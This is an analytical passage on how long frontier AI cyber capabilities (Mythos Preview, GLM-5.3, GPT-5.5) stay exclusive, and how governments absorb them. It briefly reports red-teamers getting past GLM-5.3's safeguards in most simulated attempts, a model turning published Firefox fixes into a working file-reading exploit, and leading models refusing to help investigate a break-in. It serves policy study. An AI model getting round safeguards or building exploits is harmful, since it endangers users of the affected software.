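Every figure so far counts from one release to another, but a developer can use its model before anyone else. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. If Mythos finished in mid-February, as they assume, Anthropic had it for 114 days before selling Fable 5 to the public. The lead in building models is therefore

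$$\text{lag between releases}+\text{leader's delay}-\text{follower's delay}.$$

If a Chinese developer typically holds a new model for one month before releasing it and an American developer for nearly four, the true lead is almost three months longer than the published one. Chinese developers' delays are hard to observe, and they may be growing too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to do safety work.

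Such a hidden lead helps a country's government and banks only once the developer lets them in.

### Distillation and other ways to catch up

Chinese developers keep up with far fewer chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how a poorer developer can make up for having less computing power.

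One way for followers to catch up is to copy ideas. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several other developers built their own within months, sometimes with much less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein model, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. But even a follower that understood everything on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a new training run, and the leader would keep advancing during that time.

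Distillation is a more direct shortcut and needs little data. About 4 billion tokens of a reasoning model's output are enough to pass on much of its skill, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Epoch guesses that distillation reduces the computing a follower needs by several times, but less than tenfold. To build a model that can reason across many kinds of work, the follower also has to run its own large-scale trial and error. Stealing a model's weights would avoid all this training and eliminate the lag for that model.

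The dispute over how much of China's progress comes from distillation is political as well as technical. On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported that in talks in July Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique. American developers do distil their own models, and the practice is not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to distil their models to build competing ones. One US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

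The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) sided with the agencies in a joint report in November, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A White House memorandum in April had claimed more narrowly that distilled models appear comparable to the originals on selected tests but lack their full performance. *Chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*, a security blog, disputes this, reporting that Z.ai's GLM-5.1, allegedly distilled from Opus 4.6, beat it at finding and exploiting flaws that the blog's own team had discovered, including one at a major American bank. That is one private test, and CAISI found that even the later GLM-5.2 only equalled Opus 4.6 at hacking. Still, equalling a four-month-old model is a better result than the memorandum suggests.

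GLM-5.3 is harder to explain with the American account, which credits distillation from American models. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) attributes the model's results to Z.ai being very good at its work and having built this line of models since 2021. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, so at least part of its hacking skill didn't come from American models' answers. Distillation seems to explain how Chinese developers stay close with so little computing power better than it explains their best results in any one field.

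Restricted release makes distillation harder, because a follower can't query a model it can't access. This may have contributed to Kimi K3's failure to build a single full exploit. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation, and a model that learns mainly from Claude's public answers would see few examples of work that Claude refuses to do. If so, limiting access may put followers' own models further behind, at least in the restricted skill, as well as making followers wait longer for access. In November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, partly because of a crackdown on distillation and partly because of export controls on chips. AISI's December result doesn't yet show this forecast coming true.

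Rival developers in the leading country can also end a company's lead long before a foreign follower does. OpenAI and Anthropic together released a new model every 51 days on average in the most recent of SemiAnalysis's three eras. A French or Japanese customer who can buy from either company therefore has a shorter wait for a new model, but China benefits less because neither company is willing to serve its firms.

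### How long Mythos Preview stood alone

These measurements make it possible to date Mythos Preview's period of exclusivity. For a given user, that period ends when a comparable American model goes on sale abroad, a comparable open-weight model is released, or the user gets permission to use Mythos itself, whichever happens first. The public launch on 7 April is a convenient start date, though the first partners had access several weeks earlier.

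OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale on 23 April, 16 days after the launch of Mythos Preview. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. In CAISI's tests, GPT-5.5 scored 70.5% on hacking puzzles, compared with 65.6% for Mythos Preview, and 78.0% on the private software test, compared with 80.1%. So for most work, including much security work, foreign customers waited about two weeks for a comparable model. The exception was writing exploits, where GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview on ExploitBench. GPT-5.5's safeguards also limited its use. When the AI platform Hugging Face investigated a break-in that summer, the leading American models refused to help, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 instead.

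An open-weight model that matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits arrived between late August and November, depending on the standard used. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and planned to publish the weights two weeks later, about 143 days after the Mythos launch. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, written for Anthropic in September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) said that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived". They also got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic sells a competing model and has a commercial reason to stress the danger of an unguarded one, but independent work supports the claim about skill. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet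 sent to users. For about $1,000, the model turned them into an attack that could read any file on a visitor's computer.

Working from a published fix is easier than working without one, and Epoch's hacking index rates GLM-5.3 lower, at six to seven months behind the frontier. Since GLM-5.3 came out in August, that puts it level with the leading models of late January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. By that measure, no open-weight model matched Mythos Preview until Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

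| User and task | What closed the window | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign bank, most software and security work | GPT-5.5 on general sale | 23 April | 16 |
| Foreign member of Glasswing, any task | Access to Mythos Preview | From 2 June | 56 or more |
| Chinese security agency, writing exploits | GLM-5.3 on Z.ai's own machines | 14 August | 129 |
| Foreign bank, writing exploits | GLM-5.3 weights | About 28 August | 143 |
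| Same bank, if GLM-5.3 falls short | Open applications for Mythos 5.1 | 6 October | 182 |
| Anyone else, if GLM-5.3 falls short | Kimi K3.1 Pro weights | November | 208 to 237 |

The Chinese agency's date is based on the assumption that Z.ai would give the agency access as soon as the model was ready, either voluntarily or because Beijing insisted. This is plausible, since Z.ai gave selected security partners access before it published the weights.

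An American decision about access mattered to the foreign bank only if GLM-5.3 was not good enough, or if the bank's regulators would not let it run a Chinese model or the bank itself thought doing so too risky. Many Western banks would probably have refused to run one against their payment systems, and their window would then have lasted the full 26 weeks.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, found that Mythos Preview was a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. At the old pace, the leading developers would have reached this level in about November, though rivals did not necessarily need seven months to catch up. If AISI's lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview as it had to earlier models, an open-weight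 equal would have been due between early August and early November, which is close to when the two candidates appeared. The jump put Anthropic well ahead of its competitors in April, but the lead doesn't seem to have lasted longer than an ordinary one.

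## From access to use: why governments absorb a technology slowly

In 2026, exclusive use of a new model lasted about two weeks to eight months, depending on the task and on who was waiting. The second premise of the argument for national advantage is that a government can do something useful with the model in that time. In the United States, a few small teams of security experts did, but many other federal agencies had no clear permission even to try.

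### The steps between permission and results

Governments usually absorb a technology in steps. First, someone with authority has to permit the use. For an American agency in 2026, that could mean Anthropic, the agency's parent department, the White House or all three. The agency then needs a secure place to run the model. The Pentagon rates cloud systems by "impact level", and a system needs level 5 before staff can use it for the most sensitive unclassified information. Secret and top-secret work happens on separate networks.

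Next, the agency must connect the model to its own data, such as the source code of a payroll system, which a contractor may hold. It needs staff who can tell a real flaw from a false alarm. It must also change its procedures, because a report of a flaw protects nobody until the people responsible for the system confirm the flaw, decide how urgent it is and change the software. For this reason, one person quoted in Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) said access to Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet".

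If each of these five steps took three weeks, which would be fast for a government, results would begin on day 105. A Chinese security agency could probably use an equal model to write exploits from day 129, so the American agency would have 24 days of exclusive results. If each step took four weeks, it would have none. Some steps can overlap, and an agency that already runs an older model may have finished several of them, so real cases vary a lot.

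### CISA and the NSA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps federal agencies, banks and power plants defend against hackers. Two weeks after the launch of Glasswing, Axios reported that CISA did not have Mythos Preview, although Anthropic had briefed it on the model and other parts of the government were using it. Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026) reported that the White House budget office, which oversees agencies' technology, had no plans to change policy so that agencies could get the model.

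CISA got full access to Mythos Preview in about the second week of June (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*), but still had no clear White House guidance on how to use it. Fable 5 went on public sale that week, but its safeguards made it less useful than Mythos Preview for CISA's purpose.

By 6 July the agency was searching government code for flaws, three people told Reuters (Stanciuc, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*, 2026). CPO Magazine identified the users as CISA's Attack Surface Evaluation team and reported that they had already found a "large number" of flaws. The anonymous sources did not say which agencies' code the team had checked.

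CISA waited about nine weeks for permission to use the model, then needed less than four to start getting results. The team already had the skills and procedures, because its ordinary job was to test other agencies' defences by attacking them.

The rest of CISA was in a much worse position to use what the team found. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that the agency had lost roughly a third of its workforce since the start of 2025, and that the president's next budget proposed cutting up to 766 more jobs, about a quarter of those left. Its acting director has since told staff that the agency plans to hire again. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October strategy that gives the agency a year to review its capabilities. The review period is longer than any of the exclusive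 access windows of 2026.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects classified American systems, was much faster to adopt the model. Axios reported on 19 April, 12 days after the launch, that the agency was using Mythos Preview. It did so even though its parent department, the Pentagon, had moved in February to cut Anthropic off and called the company a "supply chain risk". By early June about six Anthropic engineers were working at the NSA to help it apply the model to intelligence, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Small Wars Journal (2026). Whether they worked on attacks as well as defence is unconfirmed.

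Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood and that the NSA had been running an authorised test of internal networks. Even on the official's account, the NSA was using the model against real systems by June.

The NSA had made the quickest start of any American agency, but its work was interrupted when parts of it lost access to Mythos 5. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* attributes the loss to the export controls of 12 June, which were meant to keep the model from foreigners. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic was a separate matter. The NSA's "red teams", which attack the government's own networks to find weaknesses, had authority to use Mythos through Glasswing and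 lost it when Anthropic withdrew the model. Other parts of the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements.

| Institution | Stage reached | Date in 2026 | Days after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Using Mythos Preview | By 19 April | 12 |
| NSA | Anthropic engineers on site | By 5 June | 59 |
| CISA | Full access to Mythos Preview | About 10 June | 64 |
| CISA | Searching government code | By 6 July | 90 |
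| Verified public-sector security teams | Mythos 5.2 in GovCloud | 30 November | 237 |

Most civilian agencies were further behind. Five people told Nextgov/FCW in June that the White House cyber office had not properly briefed agencies' chief information officers on Mythos. One said that many of these officers "are arbitrarily blocked" from the model while private companies use it. Anthropic had briefed the officers itself in early May. Several had stopped waiting for access and were working with industry to install software fixes faster without it. Five anonymous sources may not be representative, and one of them said that eagerness for Mythos varied between agencies and that the White House office had sometimes lobbied for wider access. But the complaints match what happened at CISA, which should have been among the first agencies to get access.

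### How much the Pentagon uses frontier models

The best numbers on government use come from GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models. In January 2025, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI. By September 2026, 1.7 million of its 3 million personnel (57%) had used the portal, and about half a million (17%) used generative AI almost every day, according to a senior official's speech reported in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

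These figures are rough. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports a higher number from the same week in September. Weekly users cannot outnumber all the people who have ever used the portal, so either the 1.7 million total was out of date or the officials were counting different things. By either figure, the Pentagon gave a new tool to more than half of a very large workforce in under a year, which is fast for any organisation.

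For almost nine months, Google's Gemini was the only commercial frontier model on the Pentagon's generative AI portal. Officials had said in December that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow. ChatGPT and Grok arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) attributes the wait for ChatGPT to months of security testing. A foreign company could buy GPT-5.5 from OpenAI on 23 April, more than four months before Pentagon staff could use any version of ChatGPT on the portal.

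Claude never arrived because Anthropic and the Pentagon could not agree on contract terms. Anthropic wanted to bar the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered staff to remove the company's products from national security systems. In late August a federal judge called the Pentagon's actions "illegal and baseless". By then the department had spent about six months officially avoiding a company whose model the NSA was keen to use.

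The work is mostly paperwork. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT supports unclassified planning, policy, logistics and administration, and one of OpenAI's examples is filling out travel forms. In September officials were still promising to bring frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks, where much of the work that could affect a rival takes place. So the user counts show that the Pentagon can give people access quickly, but they are little help in judging whether it gained anything over China.

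A few units have gone further than handing out accounts. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team that helps units such as the 82nd Airborne Division change their workflows around the portal. This is closer to full absorption, and it proceeds one unit at a time.

### Money and organisational change

Political scientists had a theory of such differences before language models existed. Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, applies his "adoption capacity" theory to AI. The theory holds that how fast a military innovation spreads, and who benefits, depends on its financial cost and on how hard it is for organisations to adopt. The financial cost depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or exclusively military.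 Adoption is hard if the innovation disrupts what an organisation sees as its main task or threatens people with high status, such as fighter pilots in an air force. An inventor can lose its lead this way, as Britain's navy did with the aircraft carrier.

The theory fits much of what happened in 2026. Money was hardly an obstacle to using Mythos, since a government can easily afford a limited search of its code at Anthropic's prices. But the amount of organisational change required differed greatly between users. A CISA team whose job is to attack networks could take up the model without changing its purpose or losing any status. A chief information officer who wants to scan a whole department has to get permission from the White House, then find people to check the results, and interrupt systems that other officials depend on.

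The theory explains the Pentagon's ban on Claude less well. The ban came from a political dispute over contract terms, not from the model's price or the difficulty of reorganising around it.

Horowitz also argued that if the important military uses of AI stay close to commercial ones, the technology will spread rapidly between countries and early users will struggle to keep an advantage. First movers will gain more if those uses depend on secret military research or on computing that only the richest can afford. He was writing about narrow systems such as image recognition, not general-purpose models, but the capability lags of 2026 look more like his first case. An open-weight model with roughly the skills of Mythos Preview appeared within five to eight months.

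### Electricity in war

In *Engines of power*, Ding and Dafoe (2023) think that forecasts of rapid levelling confuse getting a technology with adopting it. They study electricity, the standard example of a general-purpose technology. Such technologies improve many sectors and take decades to spread through them. Ding and Dafoe argue that they change military power in three ways that a single new weapon does not: they affect many activities at once, they raise a country's industrial output, and their main effects come late.

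The delay was long even for leading powers. Inventors produced the electric dynamo in 1866 and the transformer in 1886, but American factories did not electrify in large numbers until the 1920s. For the military innovations that Ding and Dafoe trace, early adopters reached widespread use only shortly before the First World War, and later adopters did so between the wars or after the Second World War.

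One reason for slow adoption was low pay for skilled staff. Shortly before 1914 the US Army paid its electrician-sergeants roughly $40 a month, when private employers offered about $100 for similar skills. Another reason was resistance inside the organisation. The US Navy could have begun to adopt radio in 1899 but took another 15 years to integrate it fully. The technology worked well enough, but senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard ship, and captains did not want headquarters to be able to reach them.

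The main comparison is between Britain and Russia. Russia was sometimes ahead in particular military uses of electricity. In 1904 its forces jammed Japanese radio signals, the first use of electronic countermeasures in combat, and its electric mines were good enough that Japan sent a delegation to study them. The Russian military paid for research, trained scientists and subsidised domestic firms. But it could not spread electrical equipment through its forces, because the country had few electrical engineers and no leading electrical company, and it depended on imported parts. When war cut off the imports, Russian industry could not replace them.

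At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only 25 telephones and a handful of Morse machines. The Russians also did not know how to encrypt their radio messages properly, so the Germans could read their marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 Russian prisoners. Britain, with a much larger civilian electrical industry to draw on, had effective wireless communications and tracked German submarines by radio.

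Russia was poorer than Britain, which could explain the whole electrical gap between them. Ding and Dafoe test this by looking at submarines, a narrower technology of the same period, where Russia came much closer to Britain. They conclude that general poverty or a backward military culture is unlikely to explain the electrical gap, and that the weakness of Russia's electrical industry mattered more. The comparison helps, but the evidence is still limited to one technology in two countries, with one control, as they partly concede.

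Russia used a new electrical technique in battle before any other country, but this did not bring a lasting advantage, and ten years later it was among the worst-equipped great powers. If frontier AI resembles electricity, a few months of exclusive use will matter much less than how many engineers a country has and how widely its firms already use the technology. Ding and Dafoe likewise expect a broad base of engineering talent to matter more for AI than star researchers or the most advanced systems. They date the current wave of AI from the early 2010s and suggest that its full military effects may not arrive until around the 2050s.

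That date now looks late for many uses, given how quickly the Pentagon's staff have taken up chatbots. But trying a chatbot may be like installing an electric motor in an old factory. Finding software flaws may be more like the submarine than electricity, since it needs a small group of specialists rather than a whole industry. That would explain why the NSA and one CISA team could use Mythos within weeks while the rest of the government struggled.

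### Which matters more, starting first or spreading faster

Ding argues more broadly that economic leadership goes to the country that spreads a general-purpose technology widely, which need not be the country that invented it. Ding and Dafoe give an example from two rich countries. Between 2000 and 2005, decades after the first personal computers, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan, even though Japan had no trouble getting them.

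The figures come from a historical dataset, compiled by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, of how much each country used each technology. In later work, Comin and Martí Mestieri distinguished how long a country waits before first using a technology from how intensively it uses the technology afterwards. They found that over the past two centuries, differences between countries in waiting time have shrunk, while differences in intensity have grown. The differences in intensity can be large. Ding and Dafoe calculated from the same dataset that Russia's electricity output per person did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

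A simple formula connects this to early access. Let $w$ be the exclusive window, $a_L$ the time the leading country takes to absorb the model, and $a_F$ the time the follower takes once it has an equal one. Then

$$\text{lead in results}=w+a_F-a_L.$$

Suppose the window is four months and the leader needs 24 months to absorb the model. If the follower needs 30, the leader gets results ten months earlier, and six of those months come from faster absorption. If the follower needs only 18, it gets results two months before the leader. Historically, absorption times have often differed by years or decades, so these differences could easily outweigh a window of a few months.

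The formula also shows that a government too slow to meet the second premise may still gain from its head start later. If both countries need 24 months, the leader still gets results four months earlier, although neither has any while the window is open. This later gain doesn't help in a race against attackers, because the government has to finish its repairs before the attackers get an equal model. The gain also depends on the follower doing nothing while it waits. A German agency can arrange hosting, train staff and change its procedures with an older public model, then switch to the better one when it arrives. This shortens $a_F$ and may remove most of the lead.

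### Whether agents make absorption unnecessary

The electricity comparison may fail for AI in an important way. Organisations absorbed past technologies slowly largely because they lacked skills, and factories that adopted the dynamo had to train electricians and redesign their own layouts. An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out a task through many steps with little supervision, can supply some of the skills needed to adopt it. It can read old, undocumented code, write the software that connects it to an agency's systems, and check many of its own results.

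Some of the evidence from 2026 supports this. CISA's team had results within a month of getting the model. Mosk found that the firms in Glasswing more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, which they could hardly have done so quickly by retraining their staff. Pentagon staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April, just over four months after it opened.

But CISA's hackers and the software companies in Glasswing were expert users, and they worked on code, where a program can often test whether an answer is right. The 100,000 agents are harder to judge, because a count of agents does not show how many are still used or what they accomplish. In September the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said the department was still looking at how to change its approach to integrating agents. He was also worried about computing power, saying "We don't have the capacity", and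 wanted staff to use models no larger than the task requires. Agents will probably make this shortage worse, since an agent that works for hours uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question.

More importantly, agents help least with the steps that held the US government back. A better model would not have led the White House to let CISA have Mythos in April, settled the Pentagon's contract dispute or put ChatGPT on the secret network. Agents may even need more permission than chatbots. An official will want more safeguards before letting an agent change a payroll system than before letting staff ask a model about it, because the risk is much larger. Companies can often make such decisions faster than a government department, so I expect agents to help American banks and software firms use a window well before they help most American agencies.

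If agents eventually cut absorption to a few weeks everywhere, the exclusive window becomes more valuable. With one month of absorption on each side and a four-month window, the leader has three months of results before the follower gets an equal model, instead of none. The follower would then need only one month to start getting results.

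## Cyber security: which gains are exclusive and which are shared

The two American agencies that put Mythos to use within weeks, CISA and the NSA, both look for flaws so that someone will repair them. The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, and a flaw is useful for that only until someone repairs it. The third premise of the argument for national advantage is that a rival does not share the gain equally. In cyber security, whether this holds depends mostly on what the user does with each flaw the model finds.

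| What the user does | Who gains | What ends the lead over rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs software that many countries run | Everyone who installs the repair | There is little lead to end |
| Repairs its own private software | The owner and its customers | Rivals make similar repairs |
| Keeps a flaw secret to spy or attack | The holder, at the expense of others who run the software | Someone else finds or repairs the flaw |

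A large country does all three at once, and they can conflict, because fixing shared software may remove a secret flaw that the country's own spies were using.

### Repairs to shared software

The clearest case is Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Mozilla had an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, wrote in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that a single April release fixed 271 flaws the model had found. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs that month, about as many as in the previous 14 months together, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) says that its engineers also became much better at directing models and filtering out false alarms, so the model doesn't account for the whole increase.

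A Firefox user in Beijing who installs the update gets the same repairs as a user in Boston. Although the United States had exclusive use of the model, its relative advantage from these repairs was therefore close to zero. It could even have been negative, because a repaired flaw stops working for every country's spies. If the NSA had been using more of those 271 flaws than its Chinese counterpart, it lost more when Mozilla fixed them.

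Foreign users also benefit from many other Glasswing repairs. Fasano and colleagues count more than 10,000 flaws that members found in critical software, much of which is used around the world.

AI could make repairs to software flaws less widely shared. A bank that finds a flaw in a commercial operating system normally has to tell the vendor to get it repaired, and the repair then protects all the vendor's customers. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) predicted that organisations might use AI agents to write their own repairs for vendors' products. An American bank could then protect its own systems without telling anyone about the flaw.

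It would be risky for a bank to repair its own operating system with the public models of mid-2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 repair six serious flaws under varied conditions. The models seldom closed every known route of attack without also changing how the program behaved. Newer models may do better, but a bank would still want a skilled engineer to check the repair.

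### Repairs to private software

Much of the software that banks and governments depend on is used by only one institution. If a model helps an American bank repair its own payment program, no foreign bank receives the repair. The American bank gains, and the repair directly harms only would-be attackers, though they may turn to less protected banks instead.

Outsiders can hardly measure these gains because companies rarely publish them. One of the few public figures, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), comes from the company that makes the model. The figure covers issues of every kind, most of which may have been minor.

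A country's lead in private repairs stops growing once its rival has an equal model and starts its own repairs, as in the earlier example of two countries' banks. The third premise is true for this use, but the only advantage is being safer sooner, and it is temporary.

### Flaws that a government keeps secret

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw unknown to those who could repair it. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) whether the government will report such a flaw or keep it for its own use. Keeping it puts Americans at risk, since they usually run the same software. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) explains that the risk depends heavily on rediscovery, the chance that someone else finds the flaw independently and uses it against Americans. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed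 out that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last a long time, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to report the flaws the NSA holds.

The best evidence on both questions dates from 2017, before language models could find flaws in large numbers. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), from the American research institute RAND Corporation, studied more than 200 zero-days. These came from a group that searched for flaws privately, so they resemble what a government might hold. The average time from private discovery to public disclosure was 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public in less than about a year and a half, and another quarter took more than nine and a half years (SiliconANGLE, 2017). *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr and Ablon, 2017) reports that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of them in a typical year.

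Herr, Schneier and Morris got a higher estimate from different data. They collected more than 2,600 flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android operating system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two separate parties reported it before the repair became public. The rediscovery rate was 12.7% overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had two rediscoveries among 57 flaws.

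The people in this second study often used similar tools, and some were competing for the same cash rewards, so they probably found the same vulnerabilities more often than two spy agencies would. But the study could not count rediscoveries by anyone who kept quiet, including spy agencies.

A simple formula shows what these rates mean for a government's stock. If a country holds $N$ secret flaws and others rediscover a fraction $r$ of the remainder each year, then after $t$ years it still has

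$$N(1-r)^t.$$

The half-life, the time until half the stock is gone, is $\ln 0.5/\ln(1-r)$. For a stock of 100 flaws:

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Basis | Left after 1 year | Left after 5 years | Left after 10 years | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | RAND | 94 | 75 | 56 | 12 years |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, overall | 87 | 51 | 26 | 5 years |
| 20% | Close to Herr and colleagues' rate for Android | 80 | 33 | 11 | 3 years |
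| 50% | Assumed, once others have an equal model | 50 | 3 | Fewer than 1 | 1 year |

The 12-year figure is probably too long even for 2017. At a constant 5.7% a year, the average flaw would last about 17 years, but RAND measured an average of 6.9 years. That average implies a yearly loss of 13% to 14% and a half-life of just under five years. Flaws can also become public in ways other than rediscovery, which may explain part of the difference. Herr and Ablon also warned that the rediscovery percentage changes a lot with the length of time examined.

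### What an equal model does to a secret stock

All these rates come from a time when a search took scarce experts. A model can search a large program far more quickly, and an equal model searching the same program will probably find many of the same flaws. The rediscovery rate should therefore rise when the exclusive window closes. If the window lasts $w$ years, with a rate $r_0$ during it and $r_1$ afterwards, the stock at a later time $t$ is

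$$N(1-r_0)^w(1-r_1)^{t-w}.$$

Suppose the window lasts five months, which is within the range for open-weight models in 2026, and the country loses its flaws at RAND's rate of 5.7% a year during the window and 50% a year afterwards. It still has almost 98 of its 100 flaws when the window closes, but only 50 about a year later. Half the stock is gone in 17 months, compared with 12 years at RAND's rate throughout. The 50% is an assumption, and nobody knows the true rate yet.

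The rate of rediscovery may also change over time. A rival that gets an equal model could scan the most important programs in its first month, find 60 of the 100 flaws, and then find few of the others for years. Something similar happened on a small scale before AI. Herr and colleagues found that more than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

Evidence from 2026 suggests that rediscovery has sped up, though it doesn't provide a rate. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that developers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. In another case, according to VulnCheck, the security firm AISLE found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

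Anthropic gives developers 90 days to repair a flaw before publishing it. From 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others. Anthropic made the change because AI makes rediscovery more likely, according to Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*. RAND had found that outsiders rediscovered fewer than 1% of flaws within 90 days. At the assumed rediscovery rate of 50% a year, the chance would be about 16% within 90 days and just under 6% within 30.

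At first, American companies are the most likely to fix the software flaws that the NSA keeps secret for its own use. Microsoft and Apple had access to Mythos at about the same time as the agency and used it on their own products, and the NSA can no longer use any flaw they repair. The United States therefore can't get the full benefit of Glasswing and also keep a lasting stock of secret flaws in the same software.

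Flaws found through early access should stay secret longer in software that no Glasswing member maintains, such as Chinese and Russian products. Early access gives a relative advantage here because Anthropic's terms prevent the makers of those products from using the model to repair them. The advantage weakens as rivals' own models improve. Axios reported that by mid-August Z.ai was saying its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity. Comparing that list with Anthropic's would be one of the best available tests of how much the flaws found by two developers' models overlap.

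Even a software flaw that stays secret only briefly can be valuable if a spy agency uses it quickly. In RAND's data, the median time to develop a working attack was 22 days, according to Federal Times. Mythos can do this in hours for some flaws, so an agency can use far more of those it knows about while they are still secret.

### How many flaws have been repaired

Finding flaws creates a shared gain only after someone repairs them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. On 22 May it had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, which had repaired 97 of them, according to a copy of the figures posted by Openwall (2026). On 2 November the totals were much larger:

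| Stage | Number on 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to projects | 5,087 |
| Repaired by projects | 629 |

The last number is in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts it at 217 and calls the result "a staggering failure". Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked Anthropic's dashboard and found that 217 entries had the status "fixed", but that projects had released repairs for 629 flaws. The larger number is the better measure, since a repair protects users whether or not anyone marks the entry "fixed". VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so both have a commercial reason to present the figures in their own favor.

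Projects had repaired only 629 of the flaws reported to them, or 12%. That was twice the share in May, but the number still waiting for repair had tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Other efforts have the same problem. Trail of Bits, a security firm working with 70 open-source codebases, lists 2,036 reports and 466 accepted repairs.

The work is limited by how many reports people can check, both at Anthropic and among the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company lacks the staff to check most of what its models find. The volunteers then have to check each report again, and many flaws turn out to be less serious than the model rated them. Claude rated 91.5% of a sample as critical or high in severity, but the maintainers agreed for only 51.3%, by Garrity's count. Daniel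 Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five flaws that Mythos had "confirmed" and ended up with one, of low severity.

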